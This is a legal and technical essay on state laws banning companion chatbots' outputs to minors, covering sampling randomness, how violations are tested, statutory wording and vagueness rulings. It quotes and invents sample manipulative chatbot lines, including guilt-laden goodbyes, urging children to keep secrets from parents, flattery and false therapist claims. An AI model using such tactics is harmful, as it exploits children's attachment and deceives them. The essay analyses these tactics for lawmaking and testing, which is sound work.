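# Turning Bans on AI Behavior into Enforceable and Testable Law

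## What a ban on AI outputs is and what it must survive

A behavioral ban is a legal rule that forbids an AI system from producing a certain kind of output or treating its users in a certain way. Recent examples forbid chatbots from flirting with children or posing as licensed therapists. The duty falls on the operator, the company that makes the system available to users. The operator is responsible for the chatbot even when another company built the underlying model (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). Many of the new American rules concern companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, though the definition varies by statute.

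Washington State has one such rule, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires an operator to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" if it knows a user is under 18 or its chatbot is directed to minors. The listed techniques include "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete the account. A chatbot would clearly be doing this if it answered a 14-year-old's goodnight by saying how lonely the night will be. The worry has some basis in real conversations. Government Technology reports that the researcher Alexis Hiniker has reviewed transcripts in which chatbots told children "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me."

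For a parent to win a suit over the lonely goodnight, the court has to find that the operator knew the user's age or aimed the product at minors, that the child had signaled a wish to leave, that the reply simulated one of the listed feelings as part of a technique for prolonging an emotional relationship, and that the operator's measures fell short of reasonable. Ordinary evidence can settle some of these questions, but others depend on the wording of the law. "After all the time I've spent helping you, you're leaving?" plays on the child's guilt, but the clause covers feelings that the chatbot simulates, and here the chatbot doesn't simulate guilt. A judge might or might not still treat the line as feigned distress.

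A tester needs different things: accounts that look like a minor's, conversations long enough for a relationship to form, many ways of saying goodbye, and a grader, the person or model that decides whether a reply breaks the rule. The tester also needs a cut-off, but the act does not set how many rule-breaking replies make an operator's measures unreasonable.

As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225* required operators to prohibit the manipulative techniques outright, so a single bad reply would arguably have been a breach. Under the enacted text, the same reply is evidence about the operator's precautions. The way these systems work partly explains why a legislature might make such a large concession.

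### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Each token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the token's score and T is the temperature.

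In a toy case, only two openings can follow a child's goodbye: a plain farewell with a score of 3 and a plea to stay with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with the plea about 4.7% of the time. The rate rises to about 18% at a temperature of 2 and falls to about 0.25% at 0.5. The operator can therefore change how often the plea appears without changing the model.

Identical prompts often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers processing many users' requests together. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The number of requests in a batch affects that order, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest, after which the replies diverge. tianpan.co's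 *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports that in Thinking Machines' experiment, 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different replies. Where the replies first differed, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", according to tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026). When the engineers kept the order of the arithmetic constant, all 1,000 replies matched.

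An investigator who cannot reproduce a harmful reply has not shown that it never occurred, so the operator's logs matter more than a rerun. The engineering fix only makes the reply to one prompt repeatable. It does not show what the model will write when a child says goodbye in different words.

Image generators vary for a different reason. The common kind, called a diffusion model, starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt, so fresh noise gives a fresh picture. A ban on nudification, such as Minnesota's, therefore meets the same difficulty. (Nudification means using software to alter or generate an image so that a real, identifiable person appears undressed.)

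No regulator would care if an answer changed from "Queens" to "New York City", but chance also affects whether a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model across four temperatures and five random seeds. An AI grader labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. With the temperature fixed at 1, it changed within five runs for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests. Some of these changes come from the grading, since a second AI grader, which judged two of the models, agreed with the first on only 89.1% of labels. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial chatbots.

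Larsen's breakdown by topic may be more useful to people who draft laws. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that no single label covered at least 16 of the 20 answers. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that instability is concentrated where the boundary of the harm is ambiguous. This finding is tentative, because 15 requests are few and Larsen sorted the topics by keyword. If the pattern holds, models will probably follow a ban with unclear boundaries inconsistently, regardless of how a court interprets it.

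Users supply the rest of the variation. A model's reply depends on the whole conversation and on any hidden instructions from the operator. A teenager who has spent an hour directing the chatbot to play a jealous boyfriend will get a different goodbye from one who wanted help with fractions. A tester who pushes hard enough can probably get most systems to violate the ban, while one who asks only about fractions may see no violations. Neither test measures how often real children encounter them.

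### Outputs and product features

An inspector can measure the gap between the bars of one crib, and the result holds for every crib the factory makes to the same design. Some chatbot features can be checked in a similar way. An hourly notice, for example, runs on a timer that a tester can check. But a ban on outputs covers an open-ended set of replies, most of which the system has not yet produced. For such a ban, a tester can estimate a violation rate, which is the share of outputs or conversations that break the rule under stated conditions of use. If one conversation in 10,000 breaks the rule, a service with a million conversations a day will have about 100 violations daily, yet a test of 100 conversations will find no violations about 99 times out of 100.

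Because of this kind of difficulty, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, recommended objective, testable requirements on concrete product features in its testimony on the Washington bill, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). It considers the duty to disclose that the chatbot is not human concrete, but expects parties to litigate undefined phrases such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise" as questions of tone, context and intent. The enacted law kept both phrases without defining them.

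This seems right about ease of proof, but it doesn't defeat the case for the bans, because the harm that worried the legislature happens in the conversation. A chatbot can display its hourly notice on time and still plead with the child between notices. The foundation partly concedes this in its own proposal, which would have given operators a defense for taking reasonable steps on disclosure, on false claims to be human and on a crisis protocol, but not for violations of the rules on sexual content and manipulation, which are the hardest to test.

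A law that says it bans features may in fact ban outputs. New York's new law prohibits "unsafe AI companion features" for minors, but, as Fox Rothschild describes the bill, it identifies those features by the outputs they generate, such as flattery or a suggestion that the AI is human. Connecticut instead forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Read literally, "capable" would cover nearly every language model, since sampling leaves some small probability on a great many replies, so "foreseeable" has to limit the ban's scope.

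### Bans, disclosures and plans

Legislatures often put behavioral bans in the same act as other kinds of duties, and a breach of each kind leaves different evidence. A disclosure duty requires the operator to tell users something. Washington requires chatbot operators to say that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. Proving a breach means showing that a required notice did not appear.

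A process duty requires the operator to keep a procedure or produce a document. The same Washington act bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation, and requires them to publish the protocol and the number of crisis referrals in the previous year. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports that California's newest rules call for documented risk assessments and a published child safety policy. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) describes a New York law that requires developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans and alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours.

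A behavioral ban is supposed to apply to the output itself, whereas an operator can meet a process duty even if its chatbot produces terrible output, or violate one when the output is fine. In practice, the two overlap. Washington's section on disclosure also requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, which is a ban on an output inside a disclosure rule. The phrase "reasonable measures" also makes any ban it qualifies somewhat more like a process duty, because the argument in court shifts from what the chatbot wrote to what the company did beforehand.

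### How many bills and laws there are

The law firm Baker Botts (2026) reported 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in the first weeks of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has since listed about 126 bills in 37 states. Eichen and Leong counted 11 states with enacted chatbot laws in June 2026, when Hawaii's bill was awaiting the governor's signature, and Tobey and colleagues counted 12 by September 1. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

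Totals depend on which laws one counts. Tobey and colleagues leave out at least eight further state laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots. An earlier edition of the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states because it included some mental-health laws and others, like Maine's, that only require disclosure.

Some of these laws also don't ban much. In the September count, all 12 companion laws required disclosure and a crisis protocol, and all but New York's and Rhode Island's imposed heightened duties toward minors, which include most of the behavioral bans. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul later signed a law against unsafe companion features, on October 28. The law lists a dozen such features and takes effect on January 1. The state attorney general can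 sue violators, and the penalties can include damages, destruction of data and shutdown of the chatbot. A Tennessee bill that Baker Botts describes would have gone much further, making it a felony, punishable by 15 to 60 years in prison, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or to simulate human emotional relationships.

### What courts can object to

In the United States, these laws have to survive constitutional challenges, chiefly under the First Amendment's protection of speech and the guarantee of due process. A law is vague if it is too unclear to tell people what it forbids or to restrain those who enforce it. It is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately forbid. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum came close to making the vagueness objection when she told Levy that New York's law raises the question of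 "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

How strictly a court reviews a speech law depends largely on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A content-based law ordinarily faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny is milder and requires the law to advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed.

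The form of the lawsuit also matters. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to strike down a law as written, while an as-applied challenge contests only the law's use against a particular party or conduct. A company that sues early will often seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law during the case. If the law stands and the state enforces it, the parties may argue about mental state, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or disregarded to be liable. That element is hard to apply to a machine that samples its words, since the operator usually learns of a particular reply only afterwards, if at all.

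A ban faces these demands in a rough order. The legislature chooses the words, and a court decides whether they are clear and narrow enough to stand. Someone then turns the words into a test, and a judge or regulator decides what the measured rate means for the operator. Problems at a late stage often begin at an early one. For example, a ban on "excessive praise" leaves the tester to guess how much is too much. A limit of three compliments an hour would be easy to test, but the court would then have to judge a rule that also bans ordinary encouragement.

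## How the bans are worded, part by part

Companies rarely run a separate chatbot for each state, so one reply may have to satisfy several of these laws. The laws' drafters borrowed heavily from one another, but small differences in wording mean that a chatbot's plea for the user to stay may break Oregon's law yet be lawful in Washington.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. Its only rule on outputs to minors requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). Two acts from March, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Washington's act, added rules on emotional manipulation. In September, California replaced its rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which lists 14 kinds of output that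 operators must take reasonable measures to prevent (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes the old rules for minors on January 1, 2027, but its replacement list does not apply until July 1. Between those dates, California's companion chatbot statutes will contain no rule against sexual or manipulative outputs to children.

Two other states restrict claims about mental health care. Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July, bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it or representing it to the public as a qualified mental health professional (Healthcare Law Insights, 2026). From July 2027, Nebraska's LB 525 will forbid operators to program their systems to make such claims (PolicyRisk, *LB525*). It also has a list of restrictions for minors, much like Oregon's, that covers claims of sentience, displays of emotional dependence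 and role-played romance between adults and minors.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the operator must do | Price of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Users the operator knows are minors | Take reasonable measures to prevent the output | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| California SB 1119 | Children, or all users if the operator does not determine ages | Take reasonable measures to prevent the output | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
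| Oregon SB 1546 | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | Take reasonable measures to prevent the output | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater |
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | Take reasonable measures to "prevent" sexual content and "prohibit" manipulative techniques | No sum in the act, which relies on the state's Consumer Protection Act |
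| Nebraska LB 525 (care claims) | All users | Not program the claim | At least $1,000 per violation |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | The public | Not advertise or make the claim | $5,000 per violation |

### The operator, the system and the user

The companion laws of California, Oregon and Washington all bind the operator. As introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026) also covered companies that develop a chatbot, and it exempted general-purpose models not offered as companions. The enacted text drops both provisions. A lab that licenses its model to a companion app is therefore probably outside the Washington act, though a plaintiff could argue that a lab able to cut the app off "controls access" to the chatbot.

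The definitions of the chatbot differ more. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that California and Washington define it by what it can do, while Oregon defines it by how it behaves. A system meets Washington's definition if it gives human-like responses and can keep up a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's similar wording to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because a system that remembers past conversations and can meet a user's social needs qualifies even if nobody built it for companionship.

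Oregon's law covers a system that retains information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. Because "and" joins these conditions, an operator might take its chatbot outside the law altogether by switching off the unprompted questions, even if the chatbot still gave flirtatious replies. Washington's first draft had nearly the same three conditions, but the legislature dropped them.

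The exceptions also differ. Oregon exempts software that operates solely for education, no matter how human its conversation seems, while Washington exempts only narrow, curriculum-aligned tools that offer no open-ended companionship. A homework chatbot that remembers a student and asks about her weekend is arguably exempt in Oregon but covered in Washington.

The Washington State Legislature defined a user as a natural person who uses the chatbot personally and is not the operator, the developer or an agent of either. A company engineer who pretends to be 14 to test the chatbot is therefore not a user, and neither is an automated script. The replies they collect are probably not breaches in themselves, but they are good evidence of how well the operator's measures work.

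### When the duty begins

Suppose a user mentions that she has a tenth-grade biology test tomorrow. Under laws such as SB 243, the duty depends on what the operator "knows", so a company can argue that one sentence in a chat log is not knowledge. That argument is much weaker in Oregon, where "reason to believe" is enough, and Gluck thinks this wording likely obliges companies to act on such cues. Washington's act also covers chatbots "directed to minors" but does not define the phrase, and Gluck points out that the act does not authorize rulemaking to clarify it.

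A standard based on what a company knows can reward it for not asking users' ages. The Reason Foundation, however, objected that Washington's bill leaves unclear what a company should do to learn those ages, so cautious companies may collect too much personal information or restrict everyone's access to lawful services. Both avoiding the question and being overly cautious seem plausible, though probably from different companies.

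Adam's Law removes most of this argument, since an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that, for apps, the phone's operating system will collect the user's age during account setup and pass an age bracket to the developer. The law then treats the developer as knowing that bracket. For chatbots in a web browser, proposed state regulations would accept facial age estimation or government identification, but not the user's own statement of their age.

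An operator that doesn't check users' ages would have to take measures to stop its AI from expressing romantic interest in adults too. A law written to protect children could then apply to many conversations with adults, which may matter when a court reviews the law's tailoring, meaning how closely its scope matches the harm that justifies it.

### How hard the operator must try

The Washington State Legislature kept an outright ban in its substitute bill and softened it to "reasonable measures" only in the engrossed version. By then the list of manipulative techniques had grown from three to eight. According to a summary by the Oregon Legislative Assembly, Oregon's drafters likewise replaced a ban on causing certain statements with a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent them. Neither state's law specifies which measures are reasonable.

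Washington's law also uses different verbs for different bans. An operator must take reasonable measures to "prevent" sexual content, to "prohibit" manipulative techniques, and to "prohibit and prevent" claims to be human. A company could prohibit a technique with one line in the chatbot's hidden instructions, whether or not the model follows it. A court would probably find that measure unreasonable if it never worked. But the legislature used both verbs together in one place, which gives a defendant some basis for arguing that they mean different things.

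California's *AB 1064* (2025) would have set a stricter rule, barring companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Under that wording, a company with good safeguards could still have been liable if its chatbot could foreseeably behave that way despite them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but Connecticut has since enacted similar language.

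Nebraska's rule on mental health claims is much easier on operators. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *LB1185* (2026), where the rule began, an operator may not "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" an explicit statement that the service is designed to provide professional care. The legislature then passed the act containing the rule as part of *Legislative Bill 525* (2026). If a model calls itself a therapist because it learned to imitate therapists from its training data, the operator probably hasn't broken the rule, because nobody programmed the claim.

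Tennessee's felony bill, SB 1493, also required that a person act knowingly, but the act it prohibited was training the AI. Prosecutors could in principle have charged someone for knowingly training an AI to simulate human emotional relationships before any user had interacted with it.

The laws also leave open what counts as one violation. This is hard to settle for a duty to take reasonable measures, because one weak safeguard can let through thousands of bad replies. Suppose a chatbot pleads with 10,000 children three times each. An Oregon child who proves an injury but only small losses would recover $1,000 if the violation is the weak safeguard, and $3,000 if it is each reply. In California, one negligent violation affecting all 10,000 could cost up to $50 million, and counting each reply separately would triple that. Adam's Law does not define an "affected" child either, so the parties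 could dispute whether the term covers a child who had access to the chatbot but never received a plea. LegiPlex (2026) likewise gives Tennessee's penalty per violation, which might mean per advertisement or per person who saw it.

### What an observer has to establish

The statutes list the forbidden acts together, but proving them takes different kinds of evidence. For some, the AI's reply is enough. For others, an observer has to interpret the surrounding conversation, find out how the reply affected the user, or learn what the company intended.

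| What must be established | Where the evidence is | Statutory phrases |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the text | The reply | "Explicitly claim" to be sentient or human (Oregon); "directly stating" that a minor should engage in sexual conduct (SB 243); "explicitly indicates" that the service provides professional care (Nebraska's bill); presenting an AI as a qualified professional (Tennessee) |
| Its meaning in context | The conversation, plus a grader's judgment | "Suggestive dialogue", prompting a return for companionship, "mimicking romantic partnership", simulated distress at a goodbye, encouraging secrecy from parents, purchases "framed as necessary" to the relationship (Washington); "sexual innuendo" and simulated "emotional dependence" (Oregon); praise "disproportionate to the context" (SB 1119) |
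| Its effect on the user | Usage data, experiments, or a judgment about a reasonable person | Techniques that "prolong an emotional relationship" (Washington); statements that "would lead a reasonable person to believe" they come from a human (Oregon); severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" (SB 1119's risk assessment) |
| The designer's purpose | Company records and testimony | Excessive praise, isolating outputs and discouragement of breaks, each "designed to" have a stated result (Washington); rewards "with the purpose of" maximizing time (Oregon); "knowingly and intentionally cause or program" (Nebraska's bill); knowingly training (Tennessee's SB 1493) |

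Bans on text features are the easiest to test and probably the easiest to evade. New York's S9051 targeted chatbots that use personal pronouns or offer opinions to minors. A short program could find every pronoun, but a ban on pronouns would prohibit even a harmless "I don't know" while allowing an emotional appeal like "This little robot will cry all night." Opinions are harder to spot, since a grader would have to decide whether "that sounds like a good plan" is one.

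The rules on sexual content vary in breadth. SB 243 covers only a direct statement that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. Oregon's law also covers suggestions, and Washington's ban on "suggestive dialogue" applies even without a recommendation. Gluck says the Washington phrase may cover a wider range of ambiguous interactions. That wording gives children broader protection, but the grader has to interpret more.

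The mental health rules have different gaps. Suppose a chatbot tells a 15-year-old, "You have clinical depression, so let's start your treatment tonight." The chatbot hasn't claimed a license, so Tennessee's law probably doesn't apply, and Nebraska's rule on care claims applies only to explicit statements that somebody programmed. Adam's Law covers the message because its list of 14 outputs includes attempts to diagnose or treat a child, though it exempts chatbots that federal law regulates as medical devices.

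If the chatbot says only "I'm a licensed therapist", the item on diagnosis and treatment no longer applies. Oregon's rule against material misrepresentations about the chatbot's identity or capabilities would probably apply if the operator had reason to believe the user was a minor. Tennessee's law would apply only if a court treated a private chat as a representation by the company to the public.

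Some lists of banned behavior begin with words that may add another thing to prove. Oregon's operators must guard against statements that would lead a reasonable person to think a human is talking, "including" statements that simulate romantic interest. Read literally, this would let a chatbot flirt with a child as long as it was obviously a machine. The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted that, and a court could read "including" to mean that flirtation is always covered. But an operator could still argue for the literal reading and cite its own notices that the chatbot is artificial.

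Washington's opening words are similarly unclear. They describe manipulative techniques as ones "which cause" the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship, and then list them. If that description limits every item, a parent may have to show that the plea prolonged the relationship, which is difficult when the child ignored it and went to bed. If it merely introduces the list, the parent needs to show only that the chatbot made the plea.

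The limiting reading can protect helpful advice, though. One listed technique is encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults. A chatbot that advises an abused child to tell a teacher, and to keep the plan from her father, fits those words. But it is not building an emotional relationship with her, so the limiting reading would not cover it. Adam's Law deals with the problem more directly by forbidding discouraging a child from raising safety concerns with an "appropriate adult" and exempting age-appropriate information about abuse.

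California's drafters also dropped the words "designed to," which make Washington's list hard to enforce. Washington covers statements "designed to" discourage breaks, while the California item covers discouraging the child from taking breaks, regardless of intent. None of the 14 California outputs requires proof that the operator meant to get the child addicted.

This is probably the better choice for a language model, since nobody writes its replies one by one. "Designed" would have to refer to an earlier decision, such as an instruction to sound needy or a choice between two versions because one kept users online longer. But if a company trained its model on users' ratings, and users like compliments, the model could flatter children even though nobody at the company chose attachment as a goal.

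### Rewriting the lonely goodbye

Washington's clause on goodbyes applies when the simulated guilt or loneliness is "initiated by a user's indication of a desire" to leave. Applying it mainly requires judging meaning in context. It may also require proving an effect, if the opening words limit the list.

Several parts of it are unclear. The "indication" could be a plain goodnight or a series of one-word answers. "Initiated by" seems to require that the goodbye prompted the feeling, so an operator whose chatbot complains of loneliness all day could argue that the goodbye didn't prompt the complaints. "Simulating feelings" might cover a friendly "I'll miss you!" or a pirate who cries in a story the child asked for.

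The Oregon Legislative Assembly solved part of this problem. Its version covers "unsolicited" messages, which should exclude the pirate example, and extends to any other attempt "to arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". That includes "After all the time I've spent helping you, you're leaving?", which Washington's wording may not cover because the guilt is the child's. But someone then has to decide what counts as an attempt by a chatbot, and whether the words of the reply are enough to prove it.

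Adam's Law has no clause on goodbyes, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the plea discouraged a break, or that saying "I'll be so lonely tonight" amounts to claiming to be "capable of emotion".

A drafter who wanted something easier to test could write:

> When a minor states that they are leaving, the operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot's next reply from expressing a negative feeling about the departure or asking the minor to stay.

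Two graders should agree about this more often, because the clause specifies the moment to check and names two things to look for. It needs the words "about the departure" because without them it would ban "I'm so sorry to hear that" when a child logs off to visit a sick grandmother. The clause also needs an exception for emergencies, since a child who writes "goodbye forever" may be suicidal, and a good reply might well ask her to stay while the AI connects her to a crisis line.

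The narrower clause would miss many tactics. A chatbot could say "Sleep well!" and send a tearful message ten minutes later. It could ask "Leaving already?", which blames the child without expressing a feeling or making a request. It could also offer a secret, such as "Before you go, there's something I never told you about yourself." Washington's current clause probably doesn't cover the offer of a secret either, since curiosity is not one of the feelings it lists.

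A drafter could extend the clause from the next reply to the next day and also ban attempts to make users feel guilty. The longer period would require more of the conversation as evidence, and the ban on guilt would bring back the judgments about meaning that the redraft was supposed to reduce. It may be better to have testers measure compliance with the narrow clause and to keep a broader one, like Oregon's, for flagrant cases. The broader clause would still have to survive a vagueness challenge.

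### Rewriting the ban on excessive praise

"Excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" is harder to repair, because an observer must judge both whether the praise is excessive in context and what the designer intended. The wording would cover a company that used such praise to try to make children emotionally attached to its chatbot, even if it failed, but might not cover a company whose chatbot had that effect by accident.

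Because "excessive" is undefined, praise might count as excessive for being too frequent, too strong or untrue, and it can be one of these without being the others. "This essay is brilliant" is untrue of a weak essay, but it may do little to make a child attached to the chatbot. "I've never met anyone as special as you" seems much closer to that harm, but a grader can't check it against a piece of work because it isn't about one. "I'm so proud of you" may be fair when a student passes algebra after failing it twice.

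Adam's Law covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", which replaces the purpose with a comparison. The wording is a little circular, because disproportionate praise is already excessive, but a tester can apply it without the company's emails. Someone could submit essays of known quality from accounts that look like a minor's and have teachers judge whether the compliments fit.

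This version doesn't cover deserved praise that is used strategically. For example, a chatbot could save its honest compliments for the moments when a child seems about to leave. That pattern would be manipulative even though each compliment is proportionate. Oregon's clause on rewards and affirmations, given "on a variable schedule or otherwise", seems written for this case, but it applies only when the purpose is to reinforce behavior or maximize the time a user spends.

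One way to narrow the Washington phrase is to specify the kind of praise:

> The operator must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from telling a minor that they are better than other people, or that it values them more than its other users.

A grader could apply this wording from a transcript. It would allow teachers' ordinary encouragement, and it is fairly close to the language of attachment. But it would also allow a chatbot to call every drawing a masterpiece, and repeated compliments like that may keep a child talking for hours.

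Another way is to regulate the company's decision directly:

> An operator must not choose how its chatbot praises minors on the basis of how long the praise keeps them using it.

An investigator would then look for training targets, instructions and experiments that compare versions by the time users spend. The rule would still depend on purpose, but would tie it to a decision that leaves records. Outside testers could contribute little, since the same compliment would be lawful from one company and unlawful from another. A company that tuned its chatbot only to users' ratings would also comply, however much the chatbot flattered children.

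## When wording is too vague to enforce

A company that doesn't want to guess how much praise is "excessive" can ask a court to block the law as vague. This claim rests on due process, so it is separate from a free-speech claim, though companies often bring both. If a legislature loses on vagueness, it can replace the law with a clearer one, but clearer wording won't fix a law that restricts too much speech.

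### The vagueness test

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court gave two main reasons for striking down vague laws. People need a reasonable opportunity to know what a law prohibits, and officials, judges and juries need explicit standards, or they may enforce it arbitrarily. The Court still upheld the city's ban on noise that disturbed or tended to disturb a school in session. The school's normal activities gave the wording context, and the justices expected Illinois courts to apply it only to actual or imminent disruption.

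A year earlier, in *Coates v. City of Cincinnati*, the Court had struck down an ordinance that barred groups of three or more people from behaving on a sidewalk in a manner "annoying to persons passing by". Although "annoying" is a familiar word, conduct that annoys one person may not annoy another, and nobody on the sidewalk could know who would walk past next. The Court concluded that the ordinance specified no standard of conduct at all.

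How clear a law must be depends on what it regulates and how it punishes violations. Under *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), economic rules and laws with civil penalties can be vaguer, partly because businesses can study the rules in advance and ask regulators what they mean, but laws that threaten free speech must be clearer. Companion chatbot laws fall into both categories because they impose mostly civil penalties on businesses for what their chatbots write. If courts treat chatbot replies as protected speech, which is a separate dispute, they will probably apply a slightly relaxed version of the stricter test. Tennessee's bill would not have qualified for the relaxed version because it proposed felony penalties.

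*United States v. Williams* (2008) distinguishes laws whose violation is hard to prove from laws that are vague. The case concerned a federal law against offering material in a way that reflects the belief that it is child pornography. The Court upheld the law because a defendant either held that belief or didn't, even though a jury may struggle to determine which. A law is vague when it is unclear which fact the jury must find. The Court contrasted this crime with laws that depend on "wholly subjective judgments without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings".

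The same distinction applies to chatbots. A company either did or did not make its chatbot sound needy to keep children online, though this may be very hard to prove. But there may be no answer to whether "I'm so proud of you" is too much praise for passing algebra, even if a judge has read the full transcript and all the company's email.

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against sending minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online, partly because the law didn't define those terms. A speaker couldn't tell whether it covered a serious discussion of birth control. The Court decided the case on free speech grounds and left open whether the vague wording also violated due process.

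In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), by contrast, the Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist organizations "training", "expert advice or assistance", "service" or "personnel". Congress had defined several of these terms. "Training", for example, meant teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups how to use international law, which was plainly training, so the Court didn't have to decide harder cases.

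### What courts have recently decided

Since December 2025, federal judges have ruled on several state laws meant to protect people, mainly children, from harm online. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, brought all the challenges below.

| Law | Words or rule at issue | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 901, on features | Features that a platform "should have known" would cause addiction, suicide or other harms | Blocked | Free speech and vagueness |
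| Arkansas Act 901, on content | "Knowingly and willfully" connecting minors with content that promotes self-harm | Blocked | Free speech |
| Arkansas Act 900 | Practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors | Blocked | Vagueness, for this provision |
| California's design code | Uses of data "materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being" | Still blocked | Vagueness |
| Ohio's parental consent law | Sites "reasonably anticipated to be accessed by children" | State won on appeal | NetChoice failed on both grounds |
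| Nebraska's LB 383 | Age checks and parental consent for social media accounts | Blocked | Free speech |

Except in Ohio, these are preliminary rulings about who is likely to win. None of the laws targets chatbots, so applying the rulings to companion chatbot laws is partly guesswork.

Arkansas's Act 901 barred platforms from using any feature that they knew, or should have known, "causes" a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. In *NetChoice v. Griffin* (W.D. Ark. 2025), Judge Timothy Brooks found these harms clear enough but the act defective, because it didn't tell platforms what to do. A feature that leaves most people unaffected may contribute to one user's eating disorder, so a platform's liability depended on the sensitivities of an unspecified user and on what a jury later decided the platform should have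 known about them. Brooks compared this user to the passers-by in *Coates v. Cincinnati*, whose annoyance could make a sidewalk gathering illegal.

When someone searches YouTube for how to tie a noose, the site shows a crisis line and a warning, then lets the user click "show anyway". Elsewhere in the order, Brooks asked whether the act made YouTube liable for offering that button. The act forbade the harm but did not specify which precautions would be enough.

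The act's other main provision penalized platforms that "knowingly and willfully" hosted or promoted content encouraging self-harm to a minor who then attempted suicide. Brooks thought this provision was probably not vague, because it named specific conduct and required a guilty mind. He still blocked the state from enforcing it, because it restricted speech based on its content and Arkansas hadn't shown that enforcing its existing law against encouraging suicide would be less effective.

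In April, Brooks found that NetChoice was likely to win its vagueness challenge to Act 900's ban on practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors", according to Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026). This wording seems to repeat Act 901's mistake, since a platform can't tell from the practice alone whom it will affect. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports that the parties were still fighting over the Arkansas laws in October.

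The California case probably matters more to companion laws, because federal trial courts in California, Oregon and Washington must follow the Ninth Circuit. California's design code for children's online services barred a business from using a child's data in a way it "knows, or has reason to know" is materially detrimental to the child's health or well-being, according to Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026). The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) left part of an injunction against the code in place. Marmor's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) identifies the vague terms as "materially detrimental", "best interests" and "well-being", and notes that other states' design codes also use them.

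Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the court refused to block the code's coverage definition or its age-estimation rule on First Amendment grounds. But the court found that the challenged limits on data use and a ban on dark patterns, which are manipulative interface designs, were likely too vague. A companion law that survives a free-speech challenge could still lose some of its bans for vagueness.

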